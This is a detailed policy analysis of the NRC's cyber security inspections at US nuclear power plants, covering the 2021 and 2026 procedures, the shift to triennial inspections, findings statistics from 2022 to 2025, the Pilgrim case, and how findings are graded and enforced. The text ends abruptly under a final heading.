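In 2019 the NRC Office of the Inspector General found that cyber inspections took account of risk but were "not yet fully performance based". The NRC's 2021 procedure let a licensee choose to demonstrate its defences in a simulated attack and receive a shorter inspection.

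Under the current rules, the licensee must set up a virtual network that reasonably matches its plant's and attack it while NRC inspectors watch, at least 120 days before the on-site week. Inspectors receive the test plan and the results of earlier tests beforehand. They decide whether the licensee has documented its testing programme and whether the test was "authentic and realistic", meaning that the network resembled the real one and the attacks seriously challenged it. Several plants may share a test facility if the licensee shows that the set-up represents each of them.

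A successful test can replace the checks on the plant's monitoring, its analysis of whether controls work, and its layered defence. It can also replace parts of the checks on boundaries, logins and changes to equipment. In 2021 it could also replace the whole check on portable devices, but the 2026 version removed that check from the list. This was sensible because testing on a virtual network cannot show whether a technician scanned a USB drive before plugging it into the pump controller.

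The inspection then takes about 45 hours instead of 70. The 2021 figure was 42 hours, including up to 7 for watching the test. The NRC now allows up to 15 hours for watching. If the 45 hours still include that time, inspectors who use all 15 have about 30 left for everything else.

If a test exposes weaknesses, inspectors do not include them in the inspection report. The licensee must still correct them and, if they violate its plan, put temporary protections in place. This gives plants some reason to test rigorously, since a bad result does not add to their record. But the totals that outsiders rely on would not include the problems found by testing, the most realistic method.

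The public record does not show that any plant has used this shorter option. In December 2021 the NRC noted that one unnamed licensee was drafting a test procedure, but the 2026 version of the document omits the note and does not identify a finished procedure. Neither the NRC's report to Congress for 2025 nor the Inspector General's 2026 audit mentions a plant that has used the option.

If few or no plants have run such a test, the incentive may be too small. The NRC charges licensees by the hour for inspections, so a successful test saves about 25 hours of fees once every three years, plus some staff time. Building an accurate copy of a plant's networks and hiring people to attack it could easily cost more. A shared facility would spread the cost, but its operators would have to keep it matched to several different sites.

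Licensees can also volunteer performance figures, which help inspectors prepare but do not reduce the budgeted hours. These include the number of unauthorised portable devices connected to critical digital assets, and how often the plant was late to remove a departing employee's login. Another figure, how often malicious code got past the plant's boundary devices, is harder to count because the plant can include only code it later found some other way.

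### What changed between the 2021 and 2026 procedures

| | 2021 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every two years | Every three years |
| Standard team | Two NRC inspectors, two contractors | Two NRC inspectors, one contractor |
| Standard hours | 70 | 70 |
| Sample | Systems and programmes added or changed since the last visit; otherwise at least three systems | Three critical systems, chosen by risk and consequence |
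| Training, incident response and plan changes | One of five main areas | Optional |
| Corrective action | One of five main areas, with about 10 percent of the sampling | Inspectors may review a sample |
| Hours with a successful test | 42 | 45 |
| Portable devices | A test could replace the check | Inspectors still make the check |

The 2026 version is better in some ways. It has much more guidance on choosing a sample and more detailed instructions on suppliers and portable devices. For example, the 2021 text told inspectors to review purchasing controls but did not mention requests for bids or contracts.

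The 2026 version also makes it easier for inspectors to omit things. The 2021 procedure already allowed some flexibility, with a minimum of three inspection requirements and a target of four. The current procedure has an optional section and a general instruction to inspect "to the minimum number of samples", so a team that follows both will normally skip the review of training and incident response unless it has a particular reason for concern. The team will still ask whether the plant can respond to an attack, as part of layered defence, but it doesn't have to watch anyone practise.

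### Fewer visits, and the laws behind them

Two federal measures prompted the reductions. Section 507 of the ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law intended to speed up the deployment of nuclear reactors, required the NRC to identify specific improvements in a report to Congress. As part of its response, the agency reviewed how often it inspected cyber security and what resources it used. On May 23, 2025, Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to revise its oversight of reactors to reduce unnecessary burdens and concentrate on credible risks.

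The first effect came in June 2025, when the NRC told its security inspectors to examine only the minimum samples, though they could check more if a plant performed badly. Inspectors began following the new instruction on July 1.

The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) gives the staff's reasons for a three-year interval. Cyber inspections had produced many findings, which the staff thought natural for a fairly new requirement. With the first inspections finished and compliance improved, they judged that a visit every three years would be enough. The commissioners agreed on April 2, 2026, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), nine days after the revised procedure had adopted the new interval. An earlier staff paper had also raised the change, and the commissioners had approved its proposals in January.

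The staff's 2026 paper shows inspection time at each plant falling from 35 hours a year to 21, but the first figure is half of a normal 70-hour visit and the second is a third of a minimum 63-hour visit. If both figures use the minimum, the time falls from 31 hours to 21, or by about a third.

Contractor support falls much further, by almost two thirds. The old schedule had 27 inspections a year with two contractors on each, or 54 contractor visits. The new one has 19 inspections a year with one contractor on each, or 19 visits. That leaves the NRC's own inspectors with less specialist help. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that the agency had 24 qualified cyber inspectors, eight of whom had less than a year's experience.

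The staff acknowledged that, as plants install more digital equipment, the NRC could take longer to discover deficiencies that licensees do not find themselves. Little else would alert the agency between visits. Plants regularly report only one security performance indicator to the NRC, and it measures whether their intrusion detection systems are available, not the state of their cyber defences. The commissioners told staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declined significantly, but with fewer inspections the staff will have fewer chances to notice a decline.

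The interval between a plant's inspections can also exceed three years, because the NRC (2026) counts "triennial" inspections by fixed three-year cycles, not from the date of the plant's last inspection. The current cycle began in 2026 and the next begins in 2029, so inspections in January 2026 and December 2031 would satisfy the definition despite being almost six years apart. The NRC has no obvious reason to schedule them that way.

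The changes to cyber inspections were part of a wider reduction in security inspections. The NRC's *Inspection Manual Chapter 2201 Appendix A Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) replaced eleven security procedures with four, effective July 1, 2026, and cut estimated inspection time from 287 to 161 hours a year per plant. Cyber security kept its own procedure, while the NRC merged most of the others into two new ones. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, from the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, accuses the agency of cutting security oversight "to a level not seen since September 10, 2001". The group's criticism mainly concerns force-on-force exercises, the mock armed attacks that test a plant's guards, rather than cyber inspections.

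The NRC staff presentation *Cybersecurity Enhancements* describes two cyber inspections for closed reactors that return to service, one before they load fuel and one after. The NRC had previously planned a single inspection.

The contractors' role may shrink again. Staff suggested moving the specialist support in-house by 2029, and the commissioners ordered an assessment of whether the NRC could do it. The assessment must identify gaps in expertise and justify any proposal to end contractor support. The NRC is also cutting the contractors' budget for fiscal years 2027 and 2028, according to staff replies published by its Office of the Inspector General. Fiscal year 2027 began in October 2026. On June 15 the Cyber Security Branch became the Physical and Cyber Security Licensing Branch.

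## What inspectors found

Between January 2022 and September 2025, inspectors identified 339 cyber security performance deficiencies at operating plants, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General. The deficiencies involved 73 of the 147 security controls in the NEI template. The Inspector General did not list the 73, so outsiders cannot tell whether a few controls accounted for most of the deficiencies.

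A deficiency counts as a finding only if the NRC judges it more than minor. The figures below, including the number of findings each year, come from the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* (2023), which covers 2022, and from its reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The rates are calculated from those figures.

| Year | Cyber inspections | Cyber findings | Findings per cyber inspection | Findings in all other security areas | Findings per inspection in those areas |
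|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26 | 53 | 2.0 | 73 | 0.24 |
| 2023 | 32 | 94 | 2.9 | 71 | 0.25 |
| 2024 | 27 | 56 | 2.1 | 65 | 0.25 |
| 2025 | 26 | 41 | 1.6 | 20 | 0.08 |
| Total | 111 | 244 | 2.2 | 229 | 0.21 |

In 2025, cyber inspections produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants, and over the four years they produced slightly more than half. The other security areas inspected include access control, guard training, drug and alcohol testing, and the mock armed attacks.

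The 339 deficiencies average at least three per inspection, since the NRC completed no more than 111 cyber inspections in the period the Inspector General studied. The deficiencies and the 244 findings are not directly comparable, so the difference between the two totals is not a count of minor problems. The findings cover three more months than the deficiencies do. The Inspector General's staff also worked from inspection findings and sorted the problems by control, so they may have counted a finding more than once if it involved several controls.

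At least 233 of the 244 cyber findings, or 95 percent, were in the NRC's lowest grades, which indicate very low significance. The public reports do not list grades for cyber findings separately, but only 11 of the 473 findings in all security areas ranked higher, so at most 11 cyber findings did.

Totals for earlier years are incomplete. The NRC has not published a count for the milestone inspections of 2013–2015. *NRC's 2015 Security Inspections Yield Mostly Low-Significance Findings* (Tabirian, 2016) reported 138 findings for all types of security inspection in 2015, with no separate figure for cyber. For 2018–2021, the NRC reported "over 100 findings and violations" from the full-implementation inspections. It had scheduled 55 of those inspections, which suggests about two findings or violations per inspection. The same report shows that the 53 cyber findings in 2022 were 33 more than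 in 2021, so there were 20 in 2021.

### How protections failed

The NRC's *Examples of Minor Issues* (2023), a guide that helps inspectors decide whether a problem is minor, contains the fullest public descriptions of what goes wrong. Its eight cyber examples do not name plants or show how often each problem occurs. The best evidence on frequency comes from the Utilities Service Alliance, the plant operators' cooperative, which analysed the findings from all 18 inspections in 2018. The two most common kinds of finding concerned plants' assessments of their media-scanning stations and their implementation of security controls.

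The most basic failure is to leave a device off the list of critical digital assets, as happened at the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts (see below).

A plant can also list a device but put it in the wrong category. In one of the guide's examples, a licensee has classed a device as "direct", the category that needs the most protection, but has not properly applied some of the technical controls. The problem is minor if a reassessment shows that the device was "indirect" and already had the few controls that category requires. Treating the problem as minor is reasonable if the first classification was a mistake, but it also gives licensees a motive to reassess a device's category when an inspector finds a control missing.

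Portable media caused trouble at many plants. Before technicians plug a USB drive into isolated equipment, they scan it for malware at a station called a kiosk. If an attacker has tampered with the kiosk, or if its software is out of date, it can pass an infected drive as clean, and the technician will then carry the malware into the isolated equipment. Beardsley reported that inspectors doubted whether the controls on some kiosks were enough to ensure that they worked properly. After the NRC and the industry settled on guidance in March 2019, most plants changed their kiosks' configuration.

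Some plants chose controls without properly analysing the device. In one of the guide's examples, the licensee concluded that an auxiliary feedwater control system, which runs the kind of backup pump described in earlier sections, did not need a password. But the device could store one, someone might have attacked it by several routes, and the licensee had not assessed any alternative protection. Anyone who reached the controls could have changed the settings.

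The missing password is minor if it is an isolated case, the device sits under a locked cover in a locked area, and the licensee has an analysis showing that these measures block the attacks a password would have stopped. It is more than minor if someone could still reconfigure the device or if the licensee cannot produce that analysis. This test is sensible because it depends on what an attacker could do, but an inspector would usually apply it by reading the licensee's analysis and looking at the lock.

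When monitoring is weak, a device can lose its protection without anyone noticing. For instance, a restart might switch a disabled program back on at a plant that never rechecks its controls. The guide also describes a device whose software did not match the plant's record. If the record is wrong, staff may not recognise a program that an attacker has added, or may ignore a warning about a flaw in software they do not know they have.

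In another example, inspectors found many unnecessary services running on an engineering workstation between two of the plant's security levels. Each extra service is one more thing an attacker can try to exploit, and an attacker who controls a workstation in that position could use it to reach more sensitive equipment.

Overdue checks are easier to identify. A plant might have to scan for unauthorised wireless access points every 31 days but go 35 days between scans. The guide treats this as minor if the late scan finds nothing and the logs show no rogue connections in the meantime. It is more than minor if the scan is over about a week late or the plant habitually misses scans. According to Beardsley, licensees found many of these intervals hard to meet while running a plant. They proposed alternatives, and each inspection team had to rule on them until the NRC and the industry agreed on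 an acceptable set.

Plants also fell behind in assessing software flaws, and until staff assess a flaw, they do not know whether an attacker could use it. Their plans required them to consider past and present vulnerabilities for every critical digital asset, which could mean a very large number of assessments. The NRC and the industry eventually wrote guidance on which assessments to do first, and Beardsley said it had helped plants reduce the backlog.

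Cyber and physical security can overlap. In one example, an x-ray machine for screening packages stood in a warehouse outside the plant's protected area, without enough physical security. Someone who altered its software might be able to make it miss a weapon. Under the guide, a plant can make up for the missing protection with measures such as tamper seals, guard patrols, cameras that security staff watch around the clock, and a test of the machine before each use.

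### Pilgrim's 23 missing devices

Pilgrim is the best-documented case because the Cape Cod Times obtained an NRC report on it through a Freedom of Information Act request. Government Technology reprinted the newspaper's 2017 story as *Nuclear Facility Failed to Identify 23 Cyber Weak Points*.

Licensees had to identify their critical digital assets by the end of 2012, as the second of seven interim milestones. In 2015 inspectors told Pilgrim's operators that they had not met this requirement. When inspectors returned in the summer of 2017 to check a sample of the corrections, they found that the operators had still not identified and documented 23 critical digital assets, which performed functions related to safety systems and emergency preparedness. Because the inspectors checked only a sample, there may have been others.

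The 23 devices would not have received the protection the plant gave its other critical digital assets. The NRC judged the violation more than minor because it weakened the assurance that Pilgrim could withstand the design basis threat. It still rated the significance as low, and cited the plant for failing to correct a violation the agency had already identified.

Inspectors also found that Pilgrim had not properly analysed conditions at the site, including components whose loss could allow damage to the reactor or the spent fuel pool. Without that analysis, a plant may not know which devices matter most. The NRC again judged the problem more than minor, but took no enforcement action because it had no actual security consequences and was not wilful.

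Patrick O'Brien, a spokesman for Pilgrim, replied that the plant's security and computer staff had robust training, comprehensive protections and support from its owner, Entergy. He pointed to the NRC's rating of very low safety significance and said the plant had added the deficiencies to its list of problems to correct. He did not explain in his reply why the problem from 2015 was still there two years later.

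David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists said Entergy had a long history of violations at Pilgrim. He suggested the plant might have too many problems to fix, or that Entergy might not want to spend money on a reactor due to close in May 2019. Mary Lampert, director of the local group Pilgrim Watch, objected that the company was seeking an exemption from full implementation when it had not even finished the second milestone. An NRC spokesman told the Cape Cod Times that the agency would decide on the request by the end of the year.

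Lochbaum was guessing at Entergy's motives. Lampert's objection is stronger, because Pilgrim could not have completed the later milestones for devices it had missed. The violations do not show that it had failed those milestones for the devices it had listed.

The NRC had already placed Pilgrim one step above an ordered shutdown because of its wider performance, so most plants had probably kept better lists. The case still shows how much a finding of low significance can include. The newspaper did not report what the 23 devices were or whether other defences covered them, so readers cannot judge whether the NRC rated the finding correctly.

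### Why cyber leads the other security areas

The two-week inspections of 2018–2021 covered every plant's full cyber programme, but the one-week inspections that followed still produced about two findings each. The NRC expects cyber findings to decline as licensees' programmes mature. That is plausible, since plants mostly finished their cyber programmes around 2017, decades after they first had armed guards and fences.

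Inspectors told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that most programmes had not changed significantly since 2021. The Inspector General also noted that new issues kept emerging at each site. Many of the recent findings were therefore probably old weaknesses that earlier teams had not happened to sample. If so, the number of findings will not fall much over time unless plants look for these weaknesses themselves.

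Some licensees blamed unclear guidance and said that inspectors judged the same control differently. Licensees have an interest in saying so, but the Inspector General's auditors saw this themselves at an inspection in 2025. The team and the licensee repeatedly discussed how to evaluate particular controls, and the inspectors evaluated them differently from what the licensee had expected. The Utilities Service Alliance had described a similar difference of opinion since the start of its cyber project. But unclear guidance cannot account for everything, because a 31-day deadline is clear, as was the warning to Pilgrim.

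Extra inspection time does not explain why cyber security produced half the findings. Before the recent cuts, it took about 35 of the estimated 287 hours of security inspection at each plant every year, or 12 percent. Counting the two contractors who joined each team at the time would raise that share to roughly a fifth.

But a cyber inspector has far more to check, because a plant may have thousands of critical digital assets, each with its own controls. A team can therefore find several broken commitments in a single cabinet. This seems to be the best explanation for why there are so many findings and so few serious ones. Unclear guidance probably adds to the number, and immaturity has become a weaker explanation each year since 2017.

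### Why findings fell in 2025

Cyber findings fell from 56 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The NRC completed 26 cyber inspections in 2025, only one fewer than the year before, even though a lapse in government funding stopped routine security inspections from October 1 to November 12. Inspections in 2024 averaged about two findings each, so one fewer inspection would account for a drop of about two findings, out of the total drop of 15.

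Whether the plants improved is harder to test. Inspectors came every two years, so most plants they visited in 2024 had probably last been inspected in 2022. The rate in those two years was almost the same, at 2.0 and 2.1 findings per inspection. Between 2023 and 2025 it fell from 2.9 to 1.6. If programmes were steadily maturing, the rate should have fallen for both groups of plants.

Security findings outside cyber also fell, and much more steeply, from 65 to 20, although inspectors completed about as many inspections. Physical security programmes are old and unlikely to have improved that much in a single year. A change in how the NRC inspected, or in what it recorded, is a more likely cause of a fall across so many areas at once. The NRC gives its move towards more risk-informed inspection as one reason for the overall decline.

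Inspectors began examining only the minimum samples on July 1, 2025, which could have reduced the number of problems they found. This probably does not explain the whole decline in cyber findings. If half of the year's 26 inspections took place before July and produced findings at the 2024 rate, they would have yielded about 27 findings, leaving 14 for the other 13 inspections. The change would then have had to cut findings per inspection by almost half, even though the minimum inspection takes 63 hours, only a tenth less than the standard 70.

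The NRC also extended its process for resolving issues of very low significance to cover security. If inspectors used this process for problems they would once have recorded as findings, the number of findings would have fallen without any change at the plants. The report to Congress gives neither the date the extension took effect nor how often inspectors used the process.

The 2025 figures are therefore weak evidence that plants became more secure. The NRC has not published monthly counts or the number of devices inspectors examined. Together, these would help distinguish better protection from lighter inspection.

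### What the public cannot see

The NRC posts the cover letters of security inspection reports but withholds the details of the findings, a policy that dates from a decision by the commissioners in November 2004. Congress receives a fuller version of the annual report, with a non-public part that describes each finding. That part also contains the NRC's analysis of the 2022 cyber inspections, the first under the routine programme.

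As a result, the public record does not show which plants had cyber findings, which controls failed or how many devices each failure affected. It also does not show how long each weakness lasted or whether the plant had already promised to fix it. An average of two findings per inspection could mean two at every plant, or none at most plants and many at a few. Pilgrim's repeated failure would have looked the same in these totals as a new problem at a well-run plant.

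The counts also leave out any proposed finding that the NRC drops after the Cyber Security Issues Forum discusses it. The Inspector General recommended that the inspection procedure explain this process. In a July 2026 reply posted on the Inspector General's web page, NRC staff only partly agreed, because they consider these discussions internal. Outsiders cannot learn how many proposed findings the NRC has dropped at this stage, or why.

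The good reasons for keeping a plant's unrepaired weaknesses secret apply less to national totals. The NRC already collects all its cyber findings in a dashboard so that inspectors can follow trends. It could publish yearly counts of findings by type of control, and the number of repeat findings, without naming a plant or describing a device.

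## How findings are graded, and when enforcement is relaxed

At least 95 percent of the cyber findings from 2022 to 2025 received the NRC's lowest grades. Until May 2026, outsiders could not see how inspectors arrived at those grades, because the agency withheld the grading procedure. The current version, *Cybersecurity Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026), is public and took effect on May 18. Its revision history lists new content only in the test for minor problems, so the later steps have probably changed little since 2017.

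### From an unscanned drive to a finding

Suppose a technician uses a USB drive to load new settings into the backup pump's controller. The plant's cyber security plan requires staff to scan every USB drive for malware before using it, but the technician skips the scan. Months later, inspectors compare the maintenance record with the scanning kiosk's log and find that no scan was logged.

This is a performance deficiency, because the plant broke a commitment in its plan and could reasonably have prevented it. It might not be one if the technician had scanned the drive but it carried malware that no scanner yet recognised. A plant can violate a requirement without a performance deficiency, and the NRC's *Enforcement Manual* lists such violations among those for which staff may use discretion.

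The inspectors must then decide whether the deficiency is more than minor. The public record depends heavily on this decision. A licensee has to correct a minor violation, but NRC inspectors do not normally mention it in their report, and the agency takes no enforcement action. Inspectors used to compare a problem with written examples, such as the missing password described in the previous section. The NRC plans to drop those examples, and its 2026 grading procedure contains three groups of questions:

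- **Failed controls:** Did a security control fail, weaken or go missing? If so, did this cause a "substantive" decrease in the device's layered protection? Two yeses make the problem more than minor.
- **Countermeasures:** Did the deficiency create a need for other measures to block the attack route? If so, were they missing or inadequate? Two yeses again make the problem more than minor.
- **Multiple failures:** Did several controls fail on one device, or did one failed control affect several devices? If either happened, the problem is more than minor unless the plant has measures that substantially reduce the impact. If neither happened, it is minor.

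The procedure gives examples of a substantive decrease. If a plant with a working password programme misses one or two devices in a single update cycle, the problem is probably minor, but missing the same device for several cycles is more than minor.

The USB drive is harder to judge because a control clearly failed, but the decrease may not have been substantive. The procedure's examples include "failure to follow policies and procedures", which seems to fit, but the phrase appears in an example about equipment that protects other devices, such as firewalls and anti-virus systems. One team could apply it to any broken procedure and immediately call the unscanned drive more than minor. Another could reason that the example doesn't apply, because a pump controller doesn't protect other devices, and then consider the countermeasures. If the controller ran only approved programs, the second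 team might decide that malware on the drive could not have run and that the problem was minor.

### Why most findings come out Green

A problem becomes a finding if the inspectors decide it is more than minor. They then assess in four steps whether it would let a cyber attack harm a safety, security or emergency preparedness function. If the plant's defences hold at any step, the finding is Green, meaning it has very low significance.

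Inspectors begin by looking for a route to the device. For portable media, they may conclude that there is no route if five controls work. The device must not open drives or install their drivers automatically, and it must not contain unnecessary software. The plant must allow only authorised, traceable drives and clean them of malware. The technician skipped the cleaning, so there is a route.

Under the procedure, inspectors may still grade a finding as very low if only people who have passed the plant's trustworthiness checks can reach the device, and the plant would detect and respond to unauthorised access. This makes sense for someone pressing buttons on a control panel, but much less sense for an infected drive, because an honest technician can carry malware without knowing it. The provision appears in a passage about physical access, but the text does not rule out applying it to portable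 media.

Inspectors next look for a weakness that malware could exploit once it reached the controller. They consider the operating system, applications, network services and any flaws that the plant's own scans found but staff did not fix. According to the NRC, a commercial operating system without the latest updates contains known vulnerabilities, some of which an attacker may be able to use. If inspectors find no exploitable weakness, the finding is Green. They cannot check for flaws that nobody has reported, so an attacker who knew of one might compromise a controller that passed this step.

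Inspectors then assess whether the plant would detect the attack and respond in time. They ask eleven questions, including whether the detection equipment sits along the attack route, whether trained people are available around the clock and whether the plant has tested its response procedures. If every answer is yes, they may accept that the plant could stop the attack before it did harm. A single no leads to a more detailed assessment. The plant may have weeks to respond if malware sits idle on an isolated controller, waiting for instructions from the internet, but only seconds if an attacker is actively taking control of a system.

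Finally, they consider whether operators or automatic systems could limit the damage. If operators could notice the wrong pump speed and correct it by hand before the reactor needed the water, the finding would still be Green.

When all these defences fail, the grade depends on what an attack could disable. For safety equipment, the procedure works like this:

| Equipment | White | Yellow | Red |
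|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | The plant loses its outside power or its emergency alternating current | The plant suffers a station blackout, losing both | The blackout also prevents a safe shutdown |
| Reactor protection system, which shuts down the reactor automatically | The attack affects part of the system, but it still works | The system cannot do its job | The attack also causes a disturbance that requires an automatic shutdown |
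| Other systems the plant classes as highly significant to risk | One system cannot do its job | Two systems cannot do their jobs | Three or more systems cannot do their jobs |

Suppose the backup water supply is one of these risk-significant systems and has two pumps, either of which can deliver enough water. If the technician used the drive on only one pump's controller, the other pump would keep the system working and the finding would be Green. If the technician used it on both, an attack could disable the whole system and the finding would be White.

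The inspectors could not avoid a White grade just because an entirely different system could also supply water. This strictness is sensible because an attacker might disable that system too. If losing one system would stop others from working, inspectors count all of them. If the standard steps do not represent the finding accurately, inspectors can also ask for a detailed risk calculation, which may include how long the weakness lasted.

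Some weaknesses can rise above Green only after an attack has happened. If a flaw would let someone force the reactor to shut down, but would not disable any of the systems in the table, it is Green unless an attack has already caused a shutdown. A cyber finding in emergency preparedness is likewise Green unless an attack has caused the loss of an emergency planning function during a real emergency or an exercise. A plant could therefore leave its emergency communications open to attack and still receive the lowest grade. Weaknesses in security equipment are graded under a separate procedure written for physical security.

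The four steps do not apply when an actual attack harms one of the protected functions. The NRC defines "cyberattack" broadly enough to include malware that nobody aimed at the plant, so an ordinary virus on the technician's drive would count if it stopped the pump. It would not count if it only made equipment switch to a safe state as designed.

Inspectors are also not allowed to combine several deficiencies into a more serious finding. If they find the same wrong setting on 50 devices, they grade the worst case. When several deficiencies affect one device, the grade still reflects some of their combined effect, because the four steps take account of the device's actual condition. For example, an unscanned drive is more serious if the controller is unpatched, even if inspectors record the missing patch as a separate finding. The grade does not reflect how widespread a problem is, even though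 one wrong setting may be a slip and 50 suggest that the programme does not work.

Reserving higher grades for weaknesses that could lead all the way to harm is reasonable, since a real attacker would have to get past every defence. But the NRC's *Technical Basis for the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (2026) says that security grading is meant to identify declining performance before it becomes unacceptable. If nearly every cyber finding is Green, grades are not much use for this, and the NRC would have to spot a decline from the number and type of findings.

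### The Cyber Security Issues Forum

After every cyber inspection, the findings presented at the exit meeting go to the Cyber Security Issues Forum. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the required attendees are staff from the headquarters cyber branch, the inspection team and its branch chief, and a branch chief or delegate from each of the other three regions. About 80 people are invited, including every regional inspector, but many have other inspections to do. Only four inspectors who were not required to attend came to the forum on Beaver Valley.

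The purpose is to treat similar problems alike. For the USB drive, a branch chief from another region might recall a plant where inspectors treated an unscanned drive as minor because the controller ran only approved programs. The team might then drop its finding or explain why this plant was different. After the discussion, the inspecting region can keep the finding, clarify it, change its severity or overturn it.

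In July 2026, staff told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that the forum only gives feedback and that the inspection team and its branch chief make the decision. But a branch chief may find it hard to keep a finding that the other regions think is wrong.

Licensees find the process opaque because they hear one version of a finding at the exit meeting and may read another in the report weeks later, without knowing why it changed. The inspection procedure mentions the forum only vaguely and does not clearly distinguish it from a similar physical security forum that staff hold only when they choose to. When the Inspector General audited the programme, the forum's charter was still a draft.

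The staff rejected the Inspector General's proposal to explain the forum in the inspection procedure, but promised to review the charter by the end of September 2026 and make sure it clearly explained how the NRC reviews potential findings and reaches its decisions. This will help licensees only if the NRC shows them the charter. The discussions could stay private if the final report explained why a finding had changed. Those explanations would also help other plants, which have little else to show them how the NRC interprets a control.

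Licensees can formally dispute non-cited violations through a process in the *Enforcement Manual*. They can also appeal a finding's final grade to a regional administrator or office director, according to the NRC's *Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026), if they first presented their case at a conference with NRC managers or in writing. Appealing the grade is of little use to a plant with a Green finding, since Green is already the lowest grade, so the plant is more likely to argue that there should be no finding at all.

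### Different readings of the same control

Inspectors and licensees still interpret the same controls differently despite the forum, and the NRC Office of the Inspector General blamed the guidance. The NRC's guide and the NEI template describe the 147 controls in general terms, without enough detail on how far a plant must go in applying each one or how to judge the result. Licensees learn what the NRC expects through unrecorded conversations at inspections, forums and conferences. Inspectors had asked for more examples of how colleagues had evaluated particular controls, but the NRC had not updated its list of examples since November 2023. The Inspector General recommended additional guidance for both inspectors and licensees.

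The staff agreed only in part, replying in July 2026 that the lack of specific criteria was deliberate. The rule requires a result, each plant's plan describes how the plant will achieve it, and the staff want to leave the industry that flexibility. They added that neither they nor the industry thought the guide or the template needed further changes to address the recommendation. However, some licensees have complained about unclear guidance, so the industry may not be united on this.

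The staff expect the new screening questions to make inspectors more consistent. They plan to study the first 18 months of inspections under the three-year cycle and, if necessary, recommend changes to the grading procedure by September 30, 2027. The Inspector General accepted this plan but will keep the recommendation open until the staff have carried it out.

Equipment varies so much between plants that the NRC has good reason not to prescribe one technical solution for all of them. This need for flexibility is a weaker reason to leave plants unsure what counts as failure. The NRC could let a plant choose how to keep malware off a pump controller and still tell the plant in advance which results are acceptable. The new questions do not provide this, because the first is whether a control failed or was missing, which is often exactly what the inspectors and the licensee disagree about.

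The staff's study may also be hard to interpret. At 19 inspections a year, 18 months would yield about 28, nearly all at different plants. If the results varied, the cause could be differences between the plants or between the inspectors. The NRC could separate the two by giving several teams the same written case and comparing their answers.

### Good-faith discretion

Enforcement discretion is a decision by the NRC to reduce or withhold its usual response to a violation. The good-faith discretion in the milestone inspections probably helped plants little in practice, because violations of such low significance would not normally have led to a fine.

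The public accounts of these inspections do not cover what a licensee had to do to show good faith, how many violations the NRC excused, or when it stopped excusing them. Some leniency seems to have continued. Amy Roma, the nuclear lawyer, told E&E News in mid-2017 that she expected "some flexibility" in the next round of inspections for companies still making a good-faith effort. That summer the NRC took no enforcement action on one of the violations at Pilgrim, though it may have made that decision under a different policy.

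The NRC's *Enforcement Manual* has a chapter on discretion. Its categories include old design problems, violations found during long shutdowns and "special circumstances". None is specifically for new rules, but the agency can issue separate guidance for those. *Enforcement Guidance Memorandum*, issued by Pham as acting director of the Office of Enforcement, gives inspectors interim guidance on using discretion for violations of a different security rule, which covers enhanced weapons, firearms background checks and the reporting of security events. Publishing such guidance lets licensees know what to expect and lets outsiders check whether the agency followed its own policy.

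Under the manual, if staff identified a problem before a new version of the general enforcement policy took effect, they consider both the old and new versions and typically apply the more lenient one.

### Higher grades and fines

E&E News reported that by mid-2017 the NRC had not fined any nuclear operator for failing to meet the cyber rule or to report an intrusion. The NRC's published totals since then do not identify any cyber finding above Green, but the 11 higher-graded security findings of 2022–2025 may include some.

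Colour-graded findings do not normally lead to fines in any area of reactor oversight, so the absence of known fines is weak evidence that cyber security gets special treatment. The technician's unscanned drive could have led to a fine if malware on it had damaged the pump, or if a supervisor had knowingly logged a false scan.

### Was leniency justified?

The best argument for leniency in 2013–2015 is that plants did not always know what the NRC wanted, as Lawson-Jenkins's call for better guidance suggests. Punishing a company for misreading an unclear requirement does little to improve its security, and the company may spend money disputing the violation instead of fixing the problem.

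Leniency can also encourage candour. An inspection team with only a few days at a plant depends on technicians to explain what they actually do. A technician may not admit that people skip the kiosk when it is busy if the admission could lead to a large fine for the company. Roma advised operators that it was "better for you to go to them than for them to come to you". That is good advice only if the NRC is more lenient with companies that report their own problems.

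Harsh enforcement may even discourage ambitious security plans. Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University studied the cyber standards that a separate body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets for the American electricity grid. She told E&E News that auditors sometimes penalised companies for breaking their own policies, even when those policies went well beyond the standards. That gives companies a reason to promise less. The NRC can also record a finding when a plant misses a standard it set for itself, but keeping the consequences light weakens that incentive.

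These benefits are plausible, but the NRC's published totals do not show whether leniency led plants to disclose more problems. Unclear guidance also becomes a weaker reason for leniency over time. It could excuse a plant that had misclassified an obscure device in 2013, but not Pilgrim's repeat violation in 2017.

The main argument against leniency is that it can make waiting cheaper than complying. Suppose a repair costs $100,000 and inspectors have a 1 in 20 chance of finding the fault on their next visit. If the only consequence of being caught is having to make the repair, a licensee that waits would spend an average of $5,000 by then. A fine would have to reach $1.9 million before waiting cost as much, on average, as making the repair now. Licensees have other reasons to act, above all the danger to their own plants, but the NRC's penalties for most cyber violations add little to them.

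An alternative to larger fines is to make inspectors more likely to find faults. If they had a 1 in 4 chance of finding the same fault, a fine of $300,000 would be enough. The NRC could raise that chance by visiting more often or examining more devices, but since 2025 it has moved toward doing less of both.

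## What the industry said inspections cost, and the replies

The industry had asked for some of those reductions. In January 2025 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) sent the NRC *Physical and Cyber Security Input on Section 507 of the ADVANCE Act* (2025), which proposed changes to security oversight. NEI wanted the NRC to revise the frequency, length and team size of cyber inspections, arguing that plants' programmes had matured. It also wanted inspectors to ask for less information beforehand and the NRC to change how it distinguishes minor from more-than-minor violations.

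How much money this saves a plant depends on which cost it reduces. Complaints about the burden of cyber regulation tend to combine three costs: protecting and documenting thousands of devices, preparing for and hosting inspectors, and paying the NRC's fees. A plant would have to protect and document its devices even without inspections.

### Three separate costs

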